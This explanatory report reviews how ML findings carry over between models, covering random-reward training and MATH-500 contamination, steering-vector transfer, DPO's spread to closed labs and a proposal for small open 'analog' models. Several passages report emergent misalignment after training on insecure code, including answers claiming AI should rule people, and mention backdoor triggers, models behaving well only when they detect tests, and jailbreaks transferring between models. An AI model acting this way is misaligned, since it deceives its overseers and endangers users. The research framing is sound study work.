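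When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs still improved a lot by chance. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their revised abstract of February 2026 they present clipping bias as the explanation.

### Test problems in the training text

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on MATH-500 problems, because the benchmark is older than the model and such problems are online with their solutions. They gave each model the beginning of a problem and checked whether it completed the rest word for word. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question.

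The table shows how many problems each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. LiveMathBench is a newer test, and the version used here is from May 2025.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
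| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates, together with the zeros on newer problems, are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500, because skill at mathematics doesn't enable a model to guess the exact wording of half the problems in a test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

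Shao and colleagues' AIME results fit this account. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But each year's test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

Memorised problems make MATH-500 a poor measure of Qwen2.5's ability, but memorisation might not explain why random rewards work. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of five or ten steps, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. They gave higher rewards to answers closer to the true value, since an exact match to many decimal places is almost impossible. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with these rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards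 soon made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. However, their experiment changes the task as well as the contamination, from competition problems to long calculations, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

The low starting score also complicates the findings. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the fixed wording that surrounds each question. Training with the template mostly raised the model's score to the level it could reach before training when the template was left out. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team behind the original experiments, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a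 claim of better reasoning should at least require beating what ordinary prompting achieves.

### Replies on the cause

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They followed the training settings of Shao and colleagues for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point, and they calculate that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. The training results are stronger evidence than this ratio, because with random rewards the larger part of the signal has no consistent direction and tends to cancel out over many steps, while a small bias can add up.

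Chen and colleagues report, as evidence against the contamination explanation, that random rewards also improved QwQ-32B and a Llama 8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. QwQ also comes from the Qwen team, so only the Llama model is from another family. Chen and colleagues state that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The experiment shows that random rewards can work outside the Qwen family, but not that they work on problems a model has never seen. It also suggests that contamination is not enough by itself, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, gained less.

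Their own explanation is that strong models have less to lose. Suppose a group of G solutions contains c correct ones. Random rewards then cost the correct solutions an average of

c × (G − c) / G

units of the signal they should have received. In a group of 16, that is 4 units when half the solutions are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. It is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so Chen and colleagues add a second result: in strong models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong solutions. But the loss always equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given, which leaves an average of zero. The formula can account for smoother training in strong models, but it doesn't explain where an improvement comes from.

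In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a fully open model, Olmo 2 7B, to see when random rewards begin to work. They trained successive checkpoints on newly generated school mathematics problems. At early pretraining checkpoints, even correct rewards hardly helped. At later ones, correct rewards worked but random rewards remained weak. Once the model had entered mid-training, a late stage with selected and more task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also improved a great deal.

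The researchers then took two checkpoints, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same saved solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each:

| Solutions written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
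| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the number of correct solutions that happen to earn a reward can't be the whole explanation. The best runs overstate the typical gain, however. In the second row, one run reached 80.0% and accounts for about nine-tenths of the average gain, so the other 15 barely improved on average. Even if the training didn't require knowing the correct answers, picking out that run does.

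In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from random tokens, but it may have learned to use what it already knew, or to write the final answer in the format the instruction specified.

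These gains are hard to reconcile with the flat results for Olmo 2 in *Spurious Rewards*. Mao and colleagues used easier problems, trained for 500 steps instead of 300 and repeated each experiment many times, which gives rare successes more chances to occur. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the cause of the discrepancy an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

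Researchers can guard against the problem without settling the cause. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. For example, a new method that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score 25 points above the untrained model's is less than 4 points better than training with random rewards.

### Moving steering vectors between models

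Interpretability findings may also fail to carry over to other models. In the experiments on toxicity and DPO, toxic neurons explained much less of DPO's effect in Llama than in GPT-2 medium. Directions may carry over better than individual neurons, because a direction is a pattern across the whole activation and a researcher can translate it from one model to another.

A steering vector can't simply be copied, since two models usually have activations of different lengths and give each position in them a different meaning. Two groups solved this by learning a map between models, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* and Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. The simpler map is a matrix M fitted to the vectors e and e′ that the two models use for the same token:

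choose M to minimise the sum of |M e − e′|² over many tokens

Multiplying a steering vector from the first model by M then gives a candidate vector for the second. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise the results of both groups:

| Source of the vector | Target | Result as summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3B | A planted backdoor responded to its trigger less than 5% of the time, down from about 100% |
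| Llama 3, 1B or 3B | Llama 3, 8B | Seven vectors had about the same effect at each strength as the 8B model's own |
| GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | Toxicity fell by 20 to 25%, as much as in the smaller model |

A backdoor is a behaviour that a developer trains into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. For the first row, Oozeer and colleagues used a small neural network as the map instead of a single matrix. The translated vectors came within two percentage points of vectors computed directly on the target model.

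These results are more encouraging than the comparison of toxic neurons, but they come from a paper that Oozeer co-wrote and that uses them to argue for a new regulation. Upadhyay and colleagues expect a vector from a 1B model to work in models of 70B or even 700B, but none of the steering experiments they describe has a target model larger than 8B. They also cite a close match between token embeddings in models of up to 70B, which supports the idea of a map but doesn't test steering.

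A successful transfer also doesn't show what side effects the vector will have in the target model. In the tests of preventative steering, vectors for the same trait changed refusals by very different amounts in Llama and Qwen. A researcher needs internal vectors from both models to fit the map, so outsiders can't move a vector into a closed model. The model's developer could, but they could also compute a vector on it directly.

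### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5

Fine-tuning services allow some direct comparisons between open and closed models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, the user asked for code and the assistant provided code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what a user could do when bored.

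On eight selected questions, the tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended dangerous activities, and others claimed that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the misalignment, and the apparent deception of the user seems to matter.

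Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming, gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time after training on the same data. The effect carried over from OpenAI's model but was about a quarter as large. OpenAI doesn't publish how its service updates the weights, so nobody outside the company can match the two training runs exactly. The difference could therefore come from the training method as well as from the models.

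Open-weight models let other groups study the effect in more detail. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect occurred even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A small model that gives few misaligned answers after training on insecure code may therefore still be susceptible, because other data can produce a much higher rate.

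In a companion paper, the same group computed a direction for misalignment from one tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. Removing this direction from versions tuned on other data also made them much less misaligned. Since all of these versions started from the same model, the result shows that different harmful datasets can have a similar internal effect in Qwen2.5-14B. Testing whether GPT-4o has a comparable direction would require access to its activations.

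### How far the studied models are from the strongest

Whether findings carry over matters more the further the studied models are from the ones people use. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) measured this distance for interpretability research. They took 184 papers from the survey by Ferrando and colleagues and looked up the MMLU knowledge test score of the largest open-weight model in each, estimating missing scores from those of similar models.

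Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40% on a test where guessing gives 25%. LLaMA 13B, released that same month, scored above 40% even without tuning, and the strongest open-weight models soon scored far higher. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that a lack of capable models can't be the only reason researchers studied weaker ones. They also blame hardware and engineering, since a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load. The memory requirement is real, but they had an interest in this conclusion because their paper also presents software for running experiments on shared hardware.

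The survey covers research up to 2024, and repeating it with the same threshold would give too favourable a picture. Zephyr, with only 7 billion parameters, easily passed that threshold in 2023. A researcher can now choose a small model well above 40% that is still far behind the strongest ones. For example, Mao and colleagues published in September 2026 but ran their main experiments on Olmo 2 7B from November 2024, with further tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B from the same year.

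Older models can be the right choice. Mao and colleagues needed checkpoints from a known training run, and using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 makes their findings comparable with earlier results. But we need further argument to extend a conclusion about two-year-old models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to a current frontier model.

### What would justify generalising from a small model

That argument needs more evidence for some claims than for others. One small model is enough to show that narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned, and the result gives every developer a reason to check for it. But researchers can only say how often it happens in a particular model by measuring it in that model.

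Tests on several model families are stronger evidence that a method improves models in general than tests on several sizes of one family. Shao and colleagues found that models from the same family mostly responded alike, probably because they had learned from similar text. Tests on three sizes of Qwen2.5 could therefore give the same misleading result three times. The test problems should also be newer than the models, and the comparison should include a treatment that isn't expected to work, such as a random reward or an unrelated steering vector.

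Testing several sizes of a model also shows whether an effect grows or shrinks with scale. For example, testing AxBench's trained steering direction only on the smaller Gemma 2 model would have led to an overestimate of how well it works on the larger one. An effect that stayed steady from 1B to 70B would be a better basis for extrapolation, but still not to a model trained very differently.

The most convincing support for the hypothesis would be a correct prediction about a model that wasn't used to form it. If random rewards work by strengthening habits that already help, a researcher should be able to identify such a habit in a new model, predict whether random rewards will improve that model, then run the training. The table of forced Python answers is a small version of this test, since it separates the models that benefit from code from those that don't. Anyone can run the full test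 on a model with open weights, whereas only the developer of a closed model can test a claim about its activations.

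## Do closed laboratories gain from open research?

A closed laboratory can read everything that outside researchers publish about open-weight models without releasing anything in return. It can adopt their methods, use their software, and hire people who learned the field on open models. Outsiders may also find safety problems that the laboratory's own staff missed. However, the laboratory also faces more competition, because free models can take customers from paid ones and rivals read the same papers.

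Closed laboratories publish little about how they train their strongest models, so most of their gains from open research are hard to document. DPO is the easiest method to trace because it has a distinctive name and a known publication date, May 2023.

### DPO as a service for OpenAI's customers

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) launched Preference Fine-Tuning, a service that lets customers adapt GPT-4o with DPO. Customers supply pairs of answers, which may come from human annotators, tests that show users two versions, or another model. OpenAI recommended the service for tasks where the better answer is a matter of judgement, such as creative writing, and charged the same price per token as for supervised fine-tuning.

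OpenAI's service closely follows the published DPO method. Customers can set β to any value between 0 and 2. In its guide, OpenAI advises them to train on the preferred answers before running DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues did with Pythia.

At the launch, OpenAI cited one customer's result. Rogo AI, which makes an assistant for financial analysts, improved accuracy on its own benchmark from 75% with the untuned model to over 80%. OpenAI mentioned that supervised fine-tuning had trouble with unfamiliar queries but gave no score for it, so the figures don't show how much better DPO was than supervised fine-tuning.

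OpenAI is closing its whole fine-tuning platform. New users no longer have access, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, unless OpenAI shuts down the base model earlier. Tuned models will work until OpenAI shuts down their base model, which for GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. Supervised fine-tuning is ending too, so the closure isn't evidence that DPO failed.

Neither the launch nor the closure shows how OpenAI trains its flagship models. DPO suits a fine-tuning service for customers because it works from an uploaded file, has few settings and needs no separate reward model. OpenAI's own teams can collect new human judgements, train reward models and run reinforcement learning. In the experiments on Tülu 2, PPO did slightly better than DPO but required more computation, which OpenAI can easily afford.

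*3D-Properties* (2024), a study of DPO's weaknesses, states that GPT-4o and Claude "reportedly" use PPO. That is hearsay, and it illustrates how little outsiders know about the training of these models.

### Closed models trained with DPO

Amazon has been more explicit about its own models. Amazon (2025) describes the training of Nova Pro, Lite and Micro, which the company offers through its cloud service without releasing the weights. After pretraining, the company tuned the models on instructions paired with good answers and trained a reward model on human preferences. Finally, it tuned the models on preferences with "methods like" DPO and PPO.

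Amazon's Nova Pro is the clearest case of a closed laboratory using direct preference optimization (DPO) in a commercial model that competes with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon reports that it scored 85.9% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 88.7% for GPT-4o and 89.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Amazon named the same two methods in a disclosure to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. But when asked for its five largest sources of new human-generated data, Amazon gave an answer that scored zero, according to the center's *Amazon Transparency Report*. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also lets customers tune Nova models with DPO, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA.

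Alibaba's Qwen team describes its open-weight and closed models in a single report (Qwen, 2024). The team trained the Qwen2.5 series on over a million instruction examples, then with DPO and finally with GRPO. It used DPO for skills that a reward model has difficulty judging, such as reasoning and factual accuracy. The series includes two closed models, Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, which are available only through Alibaba's API. They probably had the same training, but the team doesn't say so for these two models specifically.

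| Company | Documented use of DPO | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tuning by customers | Whether OpenAI trains its own flagship models with it |
| Amazon | Training of Nova Pro, Lite and Micro; tuning by customers | How much DPO contributed, and on what data |
| Alibaba | Training of the Qwen2.5 series | Whether Turbo and Plus had the same training as the open models |

Amazon does not describe preference tuning in its report on Nova 2, the next generation of its models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company kept DPO or replaced it.

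Even where a company used DPO, we don't know how much it gained. Amazon also had PPO, so DPO may mainly have saved computation and engineering time, and Amazon gives no figures for those savings.

Open weights contributed to DPO, the method that Amazon adopted. Rafailov and colleagues needed GPT-2 large, GPT-J and Pythia to show that the DPO loss worked, though they could have derived it without a language model. A company has much more reason to try a method that has already worked on three models.

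### Software and people

Closed laboratories can also hire researchers who have already practised on open models. Arthur Conmy helped develop ACDC, an automated search for circuits, on GPT-2 small in 2023, and by 2025 he was a co-author of Gemma Scope 2 at Google DeepMind. His career alone doesn't show how common this is, or whether laboratories would otherwise have trained their own specialists just as well.

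Companies that keep their best models closed can also contribute code to open research. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) counted the public code repositories that companies maintain for their papers on language models. Microsoft had 199 and Meta had 91. Google, which keeps its largest models closed, had 118.

Companies may release research tools because they benefit from the resulting work. Gemma Scope lets outsiders study Google's models with Google's tools, so Google can probably use their findings more easily than findings about another developer's model. Anthropic may benefit similarly from releasing software for attribution graphs. Neither company has published an estimate of what it gained.

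### Outside checks on safety

Amazon's safety tests for Nova 2 show one way a closed laboratory uses outside research. Amazon used the WMDP benchmark to test for knowledge relevant to weapons, Cybench for hacking skills, and RE-Bench for the ability to do AI research. It reviewed the AI research results with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and concluded that Nova 2 was below its threshold for dangerous capability in that area.

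Public tests save a company from designing its own and let it compare its results with those of others. An outside reviewer can also make the conclusion more credible. But most of these tests only require sending prompts to a model and reading its answers. Amazon's use of them shows that it benefited from openly published research, but not that it benefited from open weights.

Researchers need open weights for checks that involve a model's activations or a change to its training. Tang and colleagues' tests of preventative steering on Llama and Qwen involved both, and their results give laboratories considering the method a reason to measure refusals as well as general knowledge. Such warnings are relevant to Anthropic, which uses steering in work reported in its system cards, though there is no public evidence that this one changed its practice.

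Some open research follows up on findings from closed models. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and others then studied it in small open-weight models. OpenAI learned about a risk in its own product, and the later studies offered possible explanations that the company could test on GPT-4o's activations.

The closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning platform means that outsiders who aren't already customers can no longer run such an experiment on the company's models. They can still tune open-weight models, but they can't check whether the result holds for OpenAI's.

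A laboratory doesn't always welcome an outside check. A report of a serious flaw can drive customers away, and the model becomes safer only if the laboratory fixes the problem. The public may benefit even without a fix, for instance because customers learn to avoid the model for certain tasks.

### GitHub activity after LLaMA's release

The cases so far concern particular methods and people. Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, looked for a broader effect among about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. He compared the change in their weekly activity after Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 with the change among about 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI. He excluded Meta's employees.

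The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the researchers:

effect = (researchers after − researchers before) − (others after − others before)

For the main measure, Habibi expressed each person's activity relative to their own average before the release. If the researchers' activity had risen by 150% and the others' by 30%, the estimate would be 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both groups' activity equally, such as holidays.

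He used two measures. Total contributions include changes to code, reviews of other people's code, and the handling of bug reports and suggestions. The narrower measure covers only code changes, called commits, in repositories that anyone can see. The table gives his main estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| Measure | All researchers | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total contributions | 1.20 (0.20) | 1.35 (0.22) | 0.89 (0.40) |
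| Public commits | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.43 (0.15) | 0.27 (0.20) |

Total contributions rose in both sectors. Public commits rose mainly among academics, and Habibi reports no notable change among industry researchers. But the industry estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.66, which includes both zero and the estimate for academics. The data therefore don't show that industry researchers responded less than academics did.

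It is also uncertain how much of the rise LLaMA caused. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and interest in language models was growing quickly. This interest affected programmers outside AI less, so they are a poor guide to what language-model researchers would have done without LLaMA. Habibi found that the researchers' activity was already rising somewhat faster than the programmers' before the release, but allowing for a steady trend hardly changed his estimates.

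OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA's release. When Habibi ended the comparison just before that date, the effect was smaller but still statistically significant. His estimates of the increase ranged from 40% to 140% across methods and time periods. He warns against strong causal claims, partly because he had no direct data on who used LLaMA.

Many of the researchers probably couldn't have used the new model in the first week after its release, because Meta was then approving access case by case and the weights did not leak until early March. This is another difficulty for Habibi's suggestion that their activity fell sharply that week because they were busy exploring the model.

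Even a precise estimate for public commits would reveal little about closed laboratories. Suppose an engineer at one of them downloads LLaMA, tests a new tuning method on it and then applies the method to the company's own model. The code stays on the company's internal systems, so the number of public commits doesn't change. It could fall if the engineer has less time for public projects. A public commit also doesn't show that its author used LLaMA.

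The industry group is also too broad to show whether closed laboratories gain. It includes anyone whose profile indicated a job at a company, so it mixes employees of closed laboratories with people at start-ups that may have built their products on LLaMA. The study supports a more indirect argument, which is that closed laboratories have more code to read and reuse if open weights lead academics to publish more of it. It doesn't measure how much of that code they use.

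### What open research owes to closed laboratories

The methods that closed laboratories adopted from open research often originated in closed laboratories. OpenAI published PPO, and its 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions became a standard reference for RLHF. Qwen cites that paper for both supervised tuning and RLHF. DPO starts from the RLHF objective.

The tests of DPO also relied on closed laboratories, using Anthropic's preference data, OpenAI's GPT-2 large and judgements from GPT-4. When OpenAI offered DPO to its customers, it adopted a method that Stanford researchers had built partly on OpenAI's published work.

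Closed models also supplied training data for Alpaca and Zephyr. Some open-weight developers can now do more of this work with their own models. Qwen, for example, used its Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining text for Qwen2.5 and to generate some of it.

It therefore makes little sense to treat open and closed research as separate and ask which has gained more from the other. DPO suggests that a closed laboratory can benefit from publishing its methods, because others improve them. But the benefit isn't exclusive, since Amazon and Alibaba could use DPO as freely as OpenAI could.

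### The costs of competition

Companies seem to be less willing to release weights when they have a bigger lead to protect. Habibi examined 86 models with MMLU scores and found that the probability of open release was 10 to 11 percentage points lower for every 10 points by which a model surpassed the best existing open model. Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than other organisations to release a model openly, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than other companies.

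The obvious explanation for the pattern is commercial, since a company can charge for a model that is clearly better than the free alternatives. Concern about misuse would also explain it, because releasing a model far better than existing open ones gives malicious users more new capability than releasing a slightly better one. Both explanations depend on the size of the lead, so the data don't support one over the other.

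Habibi built a mathematical model to explain when a company would release its weights. In the model, open release speeds up progress because outsiders improve the technology, while keeping the weights closed brings in revenue from selling access. A company with few products that use language models has little to gain from faster progress, so it prefers the revenue. A company that owns most of the possible applications also gains little from openness, because outsiders add little to its large resources. Companies between these extremes benefit most from openness.

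This result applies to a company deciding whether to release its own model. When others release theirs, a closed laboratory can use the resulting research without giving up its own weights, but it also has to compete with the free models. Habibi's model predicts that a company with a wide lead may want to make the open ecosystem less efficient to slow its rivals.

Copying also hurts closed laboratories. A competitor can train a model on a closed model's answers, a practice known as distillation, and release the result for free. The 2023 experiments on imitating ChatGPT used far smaller datasets and weaker models than a large company has today, so they don't show how much a rival could copy now.

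### Arguments and interests

The best-known statement that open models threaten closed laboratories is a memo by a Google researcher that leaked in May 2023. The researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models, and that Meta was gaining most because outsiders were improving its technology for free. The evidence included low-cost tuning with LoRA and Vicuna's scores against ChatGPT.

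The memo was right that cheap tuning would spread. Its estimate of how close open models were to closed ones was less reliable, because scores like Vicuna's mostly reflected style. The researcher was also trying to persuade Google to change its strategy, and so had a reason to stress the threat.

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness made commercial sense because Meta did not depend on selling access to its models and did not want its products to depend on a competitor's closed system. Habibi notes that a year earlier Zuckerberg had said he didn't expect large revenue from LLaMA in the near term but wanted to build the technology into all of Meta's products. This fits Habibi's model of a company with many applications, but a company whose main product is access to its model would not necessarily gain in the same way.

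Meta has since changed its own practice. It introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 but kept the weights private, then released another model in the series, Muse Glimmer, with open weights that August. Its earlier support for openness evidently did not commit it to releasing every model.

Academics have an interest in open weights because their research depends on them. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) acknowledges this about his own work as a professor at Cornell. He also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind, and he deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion. This omission matters because Google keeps its strongest models closed but releases the weights of its Gemma models.

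Artzi sees self-interest on both sides of the debate over openness. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic oppose it because good free alternatives make their high valuations harder to justify. Nvidia supports openness, and he suggests that it benefits when many customers train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face makes its money from a platform for sharing models and data.

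Artzi accepts that the laboratories' safety concerns have some merit, even if the laboratories have an interest in raising them. He compares removing a closed model's imperfect safeguards altogether to leaving a pistol on a table instead of locking it in a cabinet. A small, stable group of developers is also easier to regulate, and people can hold a company responsible if its model breaks into their systems. A developer can't withdraw public weights from a user who misuses them.

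His arguments for openness go beyond academic research. A greater variety of models could prevent a single way of thinking from dominating and make power less concentrated. People could also run models on their own devices, which would help protect their privacy.

Artzi thinks both camps neglect the question of who pays. Volunteers can write open-source software mainly by giving their time, but training a large model also requires expensive hardware and energy. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, closed laboratories are covering part of their development costs, though he notes that the evidence for recent accusations of distillation is disputed. He also suspects that Chinese industrial policy supports some open-weight developers, but stresses that outsiders can't determine how much. If so, those developers could keep releasing free models even without a way to recover their costs.

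### A proposal for small public versions

Upadhyay and colleagues, of the AI company Martian, propose a compromise between releasing the strongest models and releasing nothing. A laboratory that launches a frontier model would also have to release a much smaller "analog" of it. Outsiders could study the small model, and the laboratory would apply their findings to the large one.

The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters, or 5 to 50 billion for a model with 1 trillion. The laboratory would train it on the same data with the same objectives and a similar architecture, then tune it by distillation from the large model. After checking whether the analog made misuse easier, the laboratory would have to publish the weights under a permissive licence, along with training scripts and a general description of the data, one to three months after the large model's launch.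 The scheme would be voluntary in its first year.

A small open analog of a closed model should be a better stand-in for it than an unrelated open model, since models of one family tend to respond alike, as they did to random rewards. Outsiders could also investigate whether a behaviour in the large model has a counterpart in the small one, which they can't do with an unrelated model.

The main weakness is the limited evidence that findings would carry over to frontier models, since the steering experiments stop at 8 billion parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues write that several safety tools first developed on LLaMA later transferred to proprietary frontier models, but cite no source for this. They acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models. For example, a frontier model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, and a model a hundredth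 of its size may not detect tests at all.

Their cost estimate for an analog with 8 billion parameters is $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. The estimate includes 5,700 processor-hours for pretraining. Meta used 82,432 to train LLaMA 7B on 1 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion. Even on processors five times as fast as Meta's, training on 18 trillion tokens would cost about $4 million at the prices they assume. That is more than 40 times their total, but only about 4% of the frontier training cost implied by their 0.1% figure.

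They point out that Meta reported no measurable loss of API revenue after releasing LLaMA, but Meta's main business was never selling access to models, so its experience is a poor guide to the commercial risk for OpenAI or Anthropic. An analog's small size limits that risk, since most customers who pay for a frontier model want its full ability. The risk would be greater for a laboratory that also sells small, cheap models.

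An analog that closely resembles the large model also creates a security problem. If steering vectors transfer from the analog to the closed model, jailbreaks may transfer as well. An attacker with full access to the analog's weights could search it for weaknesses without the developer noticing, then try them on the closed model. A laboratory would have the one to three months before release to search for such attacks, but outsiders would have much longer.

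The proposed voluntary year could provide some of the missing evidence. Without disclosing the large model's weights, a laboratory could release an analog, let outsiders use it to predict how the large model will respond to a given intervention, and publish how often they were right. The results would also indicate how much the laboratory had gained from the outsiders' work.
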